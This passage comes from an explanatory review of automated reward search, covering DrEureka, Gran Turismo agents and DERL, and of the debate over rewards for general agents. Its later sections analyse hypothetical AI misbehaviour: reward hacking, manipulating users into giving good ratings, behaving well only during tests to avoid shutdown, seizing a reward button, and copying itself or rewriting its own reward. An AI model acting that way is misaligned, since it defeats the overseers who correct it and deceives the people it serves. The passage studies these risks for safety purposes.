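|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
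| DrEureka | DrEureka, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, best of 16 sets | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Ordinary Eureka produced a policy that could not walk on the real robot. Eureka lacked both the safety instruction and the varied physics, so comparing it with the complete DrEureka system cannot separate their effects. The third row is a better comparison because it also had no varied physics, yet it reached 1.21 metres per second. The safety instruction therefore seems to have made a large difference, although the two rewards came from separate searches and some of the gap could be luck.

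The first and fourth rows use the same physics ranges, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward. Their speeds are almost identical (1.32, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and 1.35), so the searched reward was about as good as the human-designed one, and most of the extra speed came from the physics ranges. The comparison is imperfect because the human-designed training covered a range of speeds, while DrEureka's aimed only at 2 metres per second.

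The paper's headline gain of 34% in speed, measured over several surfaces, came from the best of the 16 sets of ranges, which the researchers identified by testing all of them on the robot. On the standard track, the average policy was 26% faster than the human-designed one, and this figure is a better guide to what a single attempt would produce. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing a policy before deployment.

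The researchers supplied much of the reward design in the safety instruction, which asked for steady movement with little change between actions, a torso height near 0.34 metres, an upright body and legs that stay within their joint limits. GPT-4's final reward multiplies five factors, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, and each corresponds to a phrase in the prompt. The researchers did not have to write the formula or tune its constants themselves. For a later task, the prompt also recommended a scale of about 0.00001 for any penalty on motor effort.

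In a second experiment, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The best DrEureka policy turned it one and a half times, and the human-designed policy turned it half a turn. On average, the DrEureka policies turned the cube about three-quarters of a turn but held it for only 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. A designer who could not test every policy on the hand might reasonably prefer the human-designed one.

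The last task was to balance the Go1 on a yoga ball, for which no earlier reward existed. The metric counted the time steps the robot stayed on the ball. In the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person for safety, it averaged 15 seconds. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it once stayed on for more than four minutes, and it coped with grass, kicks to the ball and slow deflation. This is the best evidence that DrEureka can help with a new task, but without a hand-written reward for comparison, it is hard to tell how much work the search saved.

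More recent projects also try to specify the style of movement. A four-legged robot told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, and a speed metric would not penalise this. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) lets a user describe the gait in words. A video-language model comments on video of each trained policy, and language models use the comments to select an earlier reward and revise it. The search uses no human-written numerical metric, though the researchers wrote several to evaluate the results.

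For a simulated trot on the Go2, a newer robot from the same maker, ROOT scored 86.8% and Eureka 79.6% on a measure that combines staying upright, speed, footfall timing and smoothness. A video-language model gave both 4.67 out of 5 for matching the description. On a sideways crab-crawl for a simulated four-legged body, the two kinds of measure ranked the methods differently, so someone still has to decide which to trust. The video-language model gave ROOT 4.44 and Text2Reward 2.72, while Text2Reward scored 65% and ROOT 48% on the contact-based measure.

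Sadikoglu and colleagues also deployed a trot policy on a physical Go2. Many similar projects test only in simulation. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses language models to propose logical descriptions of a gait and expert recordings to set their numerical values. The paper states that it is not yet known whether the resulting policies work on a real robot.

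### Racing without a metric

GT Sophy is a Sony AI agent that beat top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers developed its reward over a long period. In the version used as a baseline for the later study, the reward has eight terms:

- progress along the track
- a penalty for leaving the course
- a penalty for hitting a wall
- a penalty for collisions that the agent seems to have caused, which grows with the square of the difference in velocity
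- a penalty for any collision with another car, whoever caused it
- a reward for overtaking and a penalty for being overtaken
- a penalty for large changes in steering
- a penalty for changing the steering direction too often.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried to replace this work with a search that started from a one-sentence request for an agent that wins races, obeys the usual rules and shows good sportsmanship. (The lead researcher, Michel Ma, is not the Ma who led Eureka and DrEureka.) In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter kept five, and an agent trained briefly with each of those. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using video and data from the game. One of the researchers watched the winner and typed comments for the next round.

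The search used no task metric, but the researchers needed one to evaluate the final agents. Each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, and its score was its finishing position. An agent that spent too long touching other cars or off the course counted as finishing last. The researchers took these time limits from the worst results of five GT Sophy agents, so all five passed by definition.

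The researchers ran ten searches with the full system and ten with each of two reduced versions.

| Version | Agents trained per round | Human comments | Final agents within the limits | Finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | 1 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | 5 | No | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

It is impressive that a search can match GT Sophy from one sentence, even three times in ten. Every agent used GT Sophy's learning settings, which gave GT Sophy an advantage because they may not suit other rewards. But the human comments seem to have mattered more for clean driving than the number of rewards tried. With comments and a single reward per round, eight of ten agents stayed within the limits, compared with three of ten when the system tried five times as many rewards without comments. One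 of the researchers, who knew what good racing looks like, wrote the comments, so in effect that person's judgement partly served as a metric.

The language model was still a fairly good judge. It agreed with people familiar with the game on 74% of pairs, while the people agreed with each other on 79%. The people saw only video, and when the model was also limited to video, its agreement with them fell to 63%. It therefore depended heavily on the game's data about speeds and positions, which a camera beside a real track would not supply.

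The filter compared each new reward with the language model's earlier preferences, using the coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues developed for human designers. Ma and colleagues found that the filter needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance. Each search collected at most 40, so the filter probably contributed little.

The searches mostly produced the same kinds of terms as the human designers used, including progress, collisions, leaving the track and overtaking. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match one of the best, the rewards became almost identical, so they had differed mostly in their weights. GPT-4o chose those weights without a separate optimiser.

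The full search also takes a long time. A complete GT Sophy training run takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each short run in the search was a fifth as long, so the 20 runs in one search would take about 40 days on the same equipment, not counting the final training. All the experiments used one car on one track.

The method may be more useful for behaviour that nobody has written a reward for. The researchers asked for one agent that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible. The people who watched judged that a single search was enough for each. A game studio that wants an unusual opponent may not need the best possible driver, and people can easily tell whether a car is going backwards.

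### Checks and rubrics for language models

Reinforcement learning also trains language models. The model writes an answer, receives a reward for it, and becomes more likely to write answers that earn high rewards. A program can check a mathematical solution by comparing its final answer with a known one, and can check code by running tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits of such *verifiable* rewards. They usually need problems with known answers, and many score only the end result, so a long solution with one mistake may earn no more reward than a nonsensical one.

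One way to get a denser reward is to train another model to score each step of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that using such models can lead to severe reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and that rewards based only on the outcome sometimes work better. The boat that circled in the lagoon for points is another example of reward hacking.

For open-ended work, designers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, applies to each answer. A rubric raises the same questions about weights as a driving reward. Suppose a research report earns 5 points for a correct conclusion, 3 for citing sources and 2 for stating its uncertainty. A report that cites sources and states its uncertainty but reaches the wrong conclusion earns 5 points, the same as one that only gets the conclusion right. If citations are easier to learn than correctness,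 training may improve them first and give a misleading impression of progress.

A rubric can also change during training. Shao and colleagues' DR Tulu (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model for deep research, which means writing long reports based on many sources. A language model revises the criteria in response to feedback from training, but the model that makes the revisions does not learn from the results.

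### Training a model to propose rewards

In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train the model that proposes the rewards. In their system, DERL, this proposer is a language model with half a billion parameters. It writes eight reward formulas at a time, and DERL trains a separate language model with each one. DERL then measures how many held-out problems each trained model solves and adjusts the proposer to make it more likely to write formulas like the successful ones. Cheng and colleagues call this an empirical meta-gradient, although they do not differentiate through the training runs.

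People write the ingredients of the formulas. For tasks with many steps, there are four signals. The first, g₁, is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 otherwise. The others, g₂, g₃ and g₄, are the average scores for individual steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. A hand-written rule gives these scores by checking whether each action matches the purpose that the model stated for it. One formula that the search found was

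g₁ + g₂·g₃/2 − g₄/3.

A successful attempt with signals of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0 earns 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. The formula rewards well-labelled steps early in the attempt and penalises them at the end, which a designer would probably not choose.

The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The models had 1.5 billion parameters. DERL takes its step scores from RLVMR, an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for individual steps.

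| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Equal average of the four signals | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL, a new formula each round | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

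On familiar ALFWorld tasks, averaging the signals gives most of the gain over the success-only reward. The search helps much more on new kinds of ALFWorld task. On ScienceWorld, the rise from 47.7% to 98.2% is so large that another team should check it, especially as it almost disappears on new kinds of task.

Gains in mathematics were smaller because a correct answer is already a good signal. The extra signals included whether the answer was in a box and whether the solution had numbered steps. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on two sets of problems, averaging all the signals raised accuracy on GSM8K, the easier set, from 82.6% to 86.5%, but lowered it on MATH, the harder one, from 58.8% to 55.8%. DERL's single formula used the formatting signals without this loss, reaching 87.0% on GSM8K and 60.2% on MATH.

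Each search for a single formula took between 40 and 128 training runs, so Cheng and colleagues tested on GSM8K whether the extra computation alone explained the gain. They compared three search methods on a smaller model, with 56 runs each. Final accuracy was 79.2% with DERL's trained proposer, 77.2% with GPT-4o revising formulas based on their scores, and 76.5% with random search, compared with 75.8% for the success-only reward. Smaller DERL searches, with 28 and 42 runs, reached 79.2% and 78.9%, so the lead over GPT-4o probably didn't come from one lucky search. But GPT-4o was well behind the best models by then, and a stronger model might have matched the trained proposer.

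The proposer may have learned mainly to avoid useless formulas. In one ALFWorld search, the average score on held-out problems rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.87 in the fourth, but the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. The formula above scored 0.859 in one round and 0.898 in another. With that much random variation, the search could not reliably rank the good formulas, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are better at separating working formulas from failures than at ranking the working ones.

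The models trained in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and every task had a success check or a known answer. Searching for a reward is harder where no such check exists, as in writing a research report. The outer loop would then need its own judge, and a rubric that the judge scored highly could still produce bad reports.

### Surprises outside the simulator, and who reports them

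Physical tests reveal problems that the simulator leaves out. Chiang and colleagues' robot turned more than its simulated counterpart, probably because of a delay between sensing and acting. The only failures they saw involved obstacles below the scanner's beam, such as human feet. Searching for better weights in the original simulator could not have fixed this, because the simulated robots never encountered feet.

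Physical tests can also reveal policies that endanger the robot. When GPT-4 chose DrEureka's physics ranges without the limits from the second stage, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the robot. Many immediately triggered the automatic cut-off that protects its motors. All of these policies had trained under the same searched reward as the successful ones, so a good reward alone did not make a policy safe to deploy.

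A game-playing agent is used in the same simulator it trains in, so it faces no gap between simulation and reality. However, the final Gran Turismo agents raced against the game's built-in drivers, which did not test how human players respond. Good sportsmanship matters mainly to human opponents, who may object to an aggressive overtaking move even if the cars never touch.

In all of these projects, the people who developed the search also ran the tests and chose what to publish. An unsuccessful deployment is less likely to become a paper. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested other people's methods, but only in simulation. Outside laboratories could repeat some of the physical experiments, since each of the two robots in the DrEureka study costs less than $10,000 and has an open-source simulator. A useful trial would train policies under the searched and human-designed rewards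 with the same physics ranges, then have testers run them on the robot without knowing which reward each policy used. It should also record the hours spent on prompts, metrics and failed attempts, which none of these teams reported.

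## Arguments about using search to find the reward of a general agent

Each search described so far had a narrow purpose, such as making a robot run or a language model solve mathematics problems. Some researchers expect reinforcement learning eventually to produce general agents that can do most of what people do, and those agents will also need rewards. Researchers disagree about whether a search could find a good reward for such an agent and whether anyone should rely on it. Nobody has built such an agent, so the evidence consists of arguments and analogies with evolution, human brains and much weaker systems.

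### The bitter lesson and evolution

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers do badly in the long run when they build their own ideas about thinking into their programs. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, the biggest advances came from machines that improved themselves with massive computation and little built-in knowledge.

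In *The Reward Problem*, a Google DeepMind workshop paper, Mathewson (2024) extends this to rewards. An agent in the real world will meet many new tasks, and Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning won't work there if a person must put significant effort into defining a reward for each one. He therefore wants researchers to stop writing rewards by hand.

His own examples are mixed evidence. The agent that mastered the board game Go received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, which takes about as little human input as possible. But for the video game Dota 2, experts on the game chose a weighted sum of signals as the reward, and an agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly. A search might have found those weights, since Jaderberg and colleagues used one to find reward weights for Capture the Flag. In both games, though, the rules already defined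 success.

A general agent has no such rules. The bitter lesson is about how to reach a goal, so it supports using computation to find a better reward for a given task metric, but it does not help anyone choose the metric. Mathewson thinks evolving rewards is a reasonable approach that might take a long time, but he raises the same problem by asking where the fitness function would come from. He expects humans to keep providing rewards and to be the final judges of the behaviour.

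Evolution is the best precedent for using search to find a general agent's reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's theory that the brain has two systems. One learns during the animal's life, and the other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals. If this is right, evolution was something like a reward search, with each animal's life as the inner loop and its number of descendants as the score. Ackley and Littman simulated a tiny version of this. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

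Evolution shows that an outer process can produce rewards for a generally intelligent learner, but those rewards only loosely match what that process selects for. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet many people use contraception. A search that selected for human welfare might likewise produce agents that pursue goals that were merely correlated with human welfare during the search.

### Byrnes's case for designing the reward

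Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, calls for researchers to work out deliberately which rewards would make a powerful agent care about people. His argument has four main premises:

1. Future general AI may consist of agents whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning, unlike language models that first learn by imitating human text.
2. The reward function has a huge influence on what such an agent ends up doing.
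3. Every reward that anyone has proposed so far would produce a ruthless agent, which would cooperate only when that served its own goals.
4. The human brain has a reward function that at least sometimes leads to compassion, so better rewards seem possible.

To support the first premise, Byrnes points out that a person can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that the person also benefits from evolution, years of everyday experience, and roads designed for human drivers. They are right that the comparison provides little evidence about rewards, but the premise requires only that researchers might build powerful agents of this kind.

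Another objection is that language models might become general agents first. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 post by Byrnes, notes that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, and suggests that optimists would expect such models to keep human-like goals from imitation. Byrnes agrees that imitation matters. He thinks a language model's kind behaviour is some evidence that it will stay kind, because it inherits its tendencies from people, but he expects this influence to weaken as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how much of a future system's behaviour comes from imitation, which nobody knows.

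The second premise is fairly safe to accept. Reversing the signs of a board-game reward makes an agent learn to lose instead of win. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes's longer series on the subject, describes a "reward function slot" in the source code of a future brain-like AI. Programmers could put anything in this slot, and Byrnes considers the choice an open problem.

### Why obvious rewards might produce ruthless agents

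The third premise is the most contentious. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream. The agent learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queueing is a way to get it, but this knowledge gives the agent no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Most people have social instincts that add such a reason, and Byrnes thinks this makes them wrongly assume that any intelligent agent would have one too.

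Adding a penalty for bad behaviour may not help. Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with a negative reward for getting caught lying. The two amount to the same thing because the program can penalise only the lies it detects. Suppose a lie adds 1 to the agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 10. Lying then increases its expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. A search could raise the penalty to 100, but the agent would still gain from lies with less than a 1% chance of detection, and a more capable agent would find more of them.

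Byrnes calls such rewards *behaviourist*, meaning that they depend only on what the agent visibly does and on the results. He thinks human social instincts work differently. A person can feel bad at the mere thought of a distant friend suffering, so harming the friend secretly can still feel bad. On his theory, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present and mostly stops learning when they are absent, so it does not learn that hurting an absent friend carries no penalty.

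An AI version would need a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking, which means reading some of the activity inside its network. Curiosity bonuses already depend on the learner's internal state in a simple way, but a reward for compassion would be much harder to write. Byrnes presents his account of the brain as a hypothesis that needs experimental data. In the closing post of his series, he says neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards but almost none directly on what its reward function is.

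The human example is also a weak guarantee that agents with human-like rewards would behave well. Byrnes himself uses the European conquest of the Americas to show what a more powerful group may do to a weaker one, and the conquerors presumably had ordinary human social instincts. Even a perfect copy of the human reward function could therefore produce agents that treat outsiders terribly, especially if the agents became much more powerful than people.

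### Rewards from measured outcomes and user feedback

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Sutton (2025) are more optimistic about adjusting rewards automatically. They object to training agents on *human prejudgement*, where a person rates an action before anyone knows its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

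They propose *grounded* rewards, which come from measured results. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. People can still supply the measurement. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

A single measurement cannot serve as the reward for an assistant with many different tasks, so a neural network would combine measured signals into a reward that suits the user's goal. The user would report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the network in response. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. In reward search terms, user satisfaction is the task metric, and the outer loop searches over ways to combine the signals. Unlike Eureka, this system would revise the reward while one agent continued to learn.

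Silver and Sutton see this as a safety benefit because people could correct a bad reward gradually. They mention a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. With their system, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened. They admit that the system cannot guarantee perfect alignment and that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

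Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward instead measures the user's fitness, a sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise. Adding user satisfaction to the reward does not solve the problem, since the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good ratings.

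He then imagines an outer loop that sets the weights on 100 such signals. He argues that if every combination of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them. He calls this space of rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". He says he is guessing at the details, because Silver and Sutton's description is short.

Byrnes's objection about manipulated ratings is his strongest, because it applies to the system's top-level metric. His claim that all combinations are dangerous is harder to establish. He gives several convincing examples and offers to find a flaw in any reward that someone writes down, but this is not a proof. His examples also assume an agent powerful enough to coerce people and get away with it. With a weaker agent, users might notice the problem and correct it, much as Silver and Sutton suggest.

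*Foom & Doom 2*, another post by Byrnes, is pessimistic for the further reason that programmers write rewards in code, not natural language. But the code can call a language model to apply written instructions, as RDA's judge does, which makes this less of an obstacle. A commenter on Byrnes's call for a new field makes a similar point about companies that train language models on written principles. Byrnes answers that a learned judge changes how an agent can exploit the reward but does not stop the agent from exploiting it.

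Another reader asked Byrnes whether researchers could run simulations of many interacting agents and search for good rewards there. Byrnes repeated that they first need a theory that identifies a family of rewards with some good members. But he agreed that the best settings within such a family might be very hard to predict without trial and error. He noted that people's innate drives vary in strength and that almost any drive causes serious problems at either extreme. Search would then be used much as it was in Sorg and colleagues' experiments, where the researchers chose the terms and the search set their weights.

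Such a search would still need the right metric. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that becomes compassionate towards other AIs in the simulation but remains indifferent to humans. This AI would score highly if the metric were cooperation inside the simulation.

### The cost of a trial

A search over general agents would be very slow if each one needed long experience before anyone could judge it. If each agent took a year to train, five rounds of a search like Eureka's would take five years, however many machines ran at once. A single round of 80 agents would take one year, but the designer would have no chance to learn from early mistakes. Silver and Sutton note that learning from the physical world takes time; a drug trial, for example, cannot finish overnight. They think this would naturally slow AI that improves itself, but it would also slow the search for a safe reward.

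If evolution is a guide, searching for a reward function could take an impractical amount of computation. A commenter on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton estimated that evolution used at least 10⁴² computer operations to make humans good at learning from rewards. A computer performing 10²¹ operations per second would need about 30 trillion years to match that. Byrnes answered that the better comparison is with what one human learns in a lifetime, which takes a modest amount of computation.

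An estimate based on a single lifetime is too low, because a reward search needs many lifetimes. But evolution also had to produce the learning algorithm and the body, so an estimate based on all of evolution is probably far too high for a search that starts with a working learner and varies only the reward.

Designers could save time by testing rewards on smaller agents or over shorter lives, as EvoNav does for robots. That is risky for a general agent because Pan and colleagues found that a proxy reward could work with weak agents and fail suddenly with stronger ones. Silver and Sutton's approach avoids separate trials by revising the reward during one agent's life, but then the mistakes happen in the real world.

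### Whether trials would reveal the danger

Byrnes calls the cycle of training an agent, watching it and revising the reward or the environment "the usual agent debugging loop". He thinks this works well today and will keep working for some time. It would have fixed the boat in CoastRunners, for example. He has also said that Text2Reward would fail for powerful agents because, as he understands it, Text2Reward relies on the same loop.

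Byrnes's reason is that a good enough planner would treat the programmers' reaction as one more obstacle. If it expected them to shut it down for misbehaving, it could behave well until they could no longer shut it down. He compares this to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed.

This would be a serious problem for a search, because the outer loop can select only on behaviour seen in tests. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate rewards, 10 produce trustworthy agents, 100 produce agents that behave well only during tests, and 890 produce agents that misbehave openly. Testing removes the 890 and leaves 110, of which only one in 11 is trustworthy. Trying 10,000 rewards would leave more agents but wouldn't increase the proportion that are trustworthy.

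Better tests might filter out more of the deceptive agents. If each deceptive agent had a 10% chance of revealing itself in every test, then after 20 independent tests only about 12 of the 100 would remain, alongside the 10 trustworthy ones. After 50 tests there would probably be one or none. But this calculation assumes that the agents reveal themselves at random. An agent that could reliably distinguish a test from real use would pass all 50. Byrnes also worries that developers would train away early warning signs and then wrongly believe they had solved the problem.

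One commenter thought that reward hacking might limit progress before agents became dangerous. An AI that did research but wrote impressive, worthless papers would be of little use, so developers would have to solve the problem to get capable agents. Byrnes replied that developers could delay the reward. A person could promise to press a reward button only after the agent had earned $1 billion and the money had stayed in the bank for a while. The agent would have to be good at learning from very rare rewards, but he expects that ability to arrive before general AI.

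The commenter objected that the agent might seize the button, so giving it such a task safely would already require solving much of the problem. Byrnes agreed that the method would eventually fail for this reason, but thought developers could make a lot of money before then.

They also disagreed about whether people could use the same method to get help with AI safety research. The commenter thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Byrnes thinks an agent rewarded for convincing people would learn to produce convincing arguments, and he points to the long-running disagreements among safety researchers as proof that bad arguments can convince them. A search for a safe reward has the same weakness if it judges each reward by whether experts approve of the resulting agent.

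### Good rewards and bad goals

Even a perfect reward might not produce an agent with the right goals. *Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent learns a goal that fits the reward during training but differs from it in new situations. Suppose the water in Hungry-Thirsty is always in the north-west corner during training. An agent that learns to go to the water will earn exactly the same reward as one that learns to go to the north-west corner, so training doesn't distinguish the two goals. If someone then moves the water, the second agent will walk to an empty corner.

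Byrnes explains how this could matter for an agent that plans. Such an agent usually judges a plan with a learned *value function*, which estimates how much reward the plan will lead to. The reward function scores the result only after the agent acts. If a plan turns out badly, the agent can correct the estimate and do better next time. But if the agent's plan was to copy itself onto other computers or rewrite its own reward function, the correction may come too late.

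His clearest example is that many people refuse addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would trigger the brain's reward system. Their learned values override the reward they would receive. This is good for them, but if an agent did the same, a programmer who wrote its reward and expected the agent to pursue it would have lost control of the agent's goals.

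A commenter drew a different lesson from this example, arguing that a learner that relies only on its own rewards will eventually try to trigger them directly, and that people mostly resist because evolution made them care about the outside world. The commenter concluded that an AI would have to get its concern for people from an outer process or by imitation. Byrnes replied that reinforcement learners tend to want the things that came just before the reward, not the reward signal itself. An agent rewarded when someone presses a button may want people to press the button without wanting to short-circuit the wire behind it. He added that evolution works partly through rewards anyway, for example by giving people a fear of heights from which they learn to avoid cliffs.

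A reward search has some protection against goal misgeneralisation because it scores trained agents. In the gridworld, testing with the water in a different corner would expose the mistake. But the search can vary only the conditions its designers can create, and they cannot safely test what an agent would do with the power to take over its own reward button. The protection also applies only to the agent they tested, because a new one trained under the winning reward, with different experiences, might learn a different goal.
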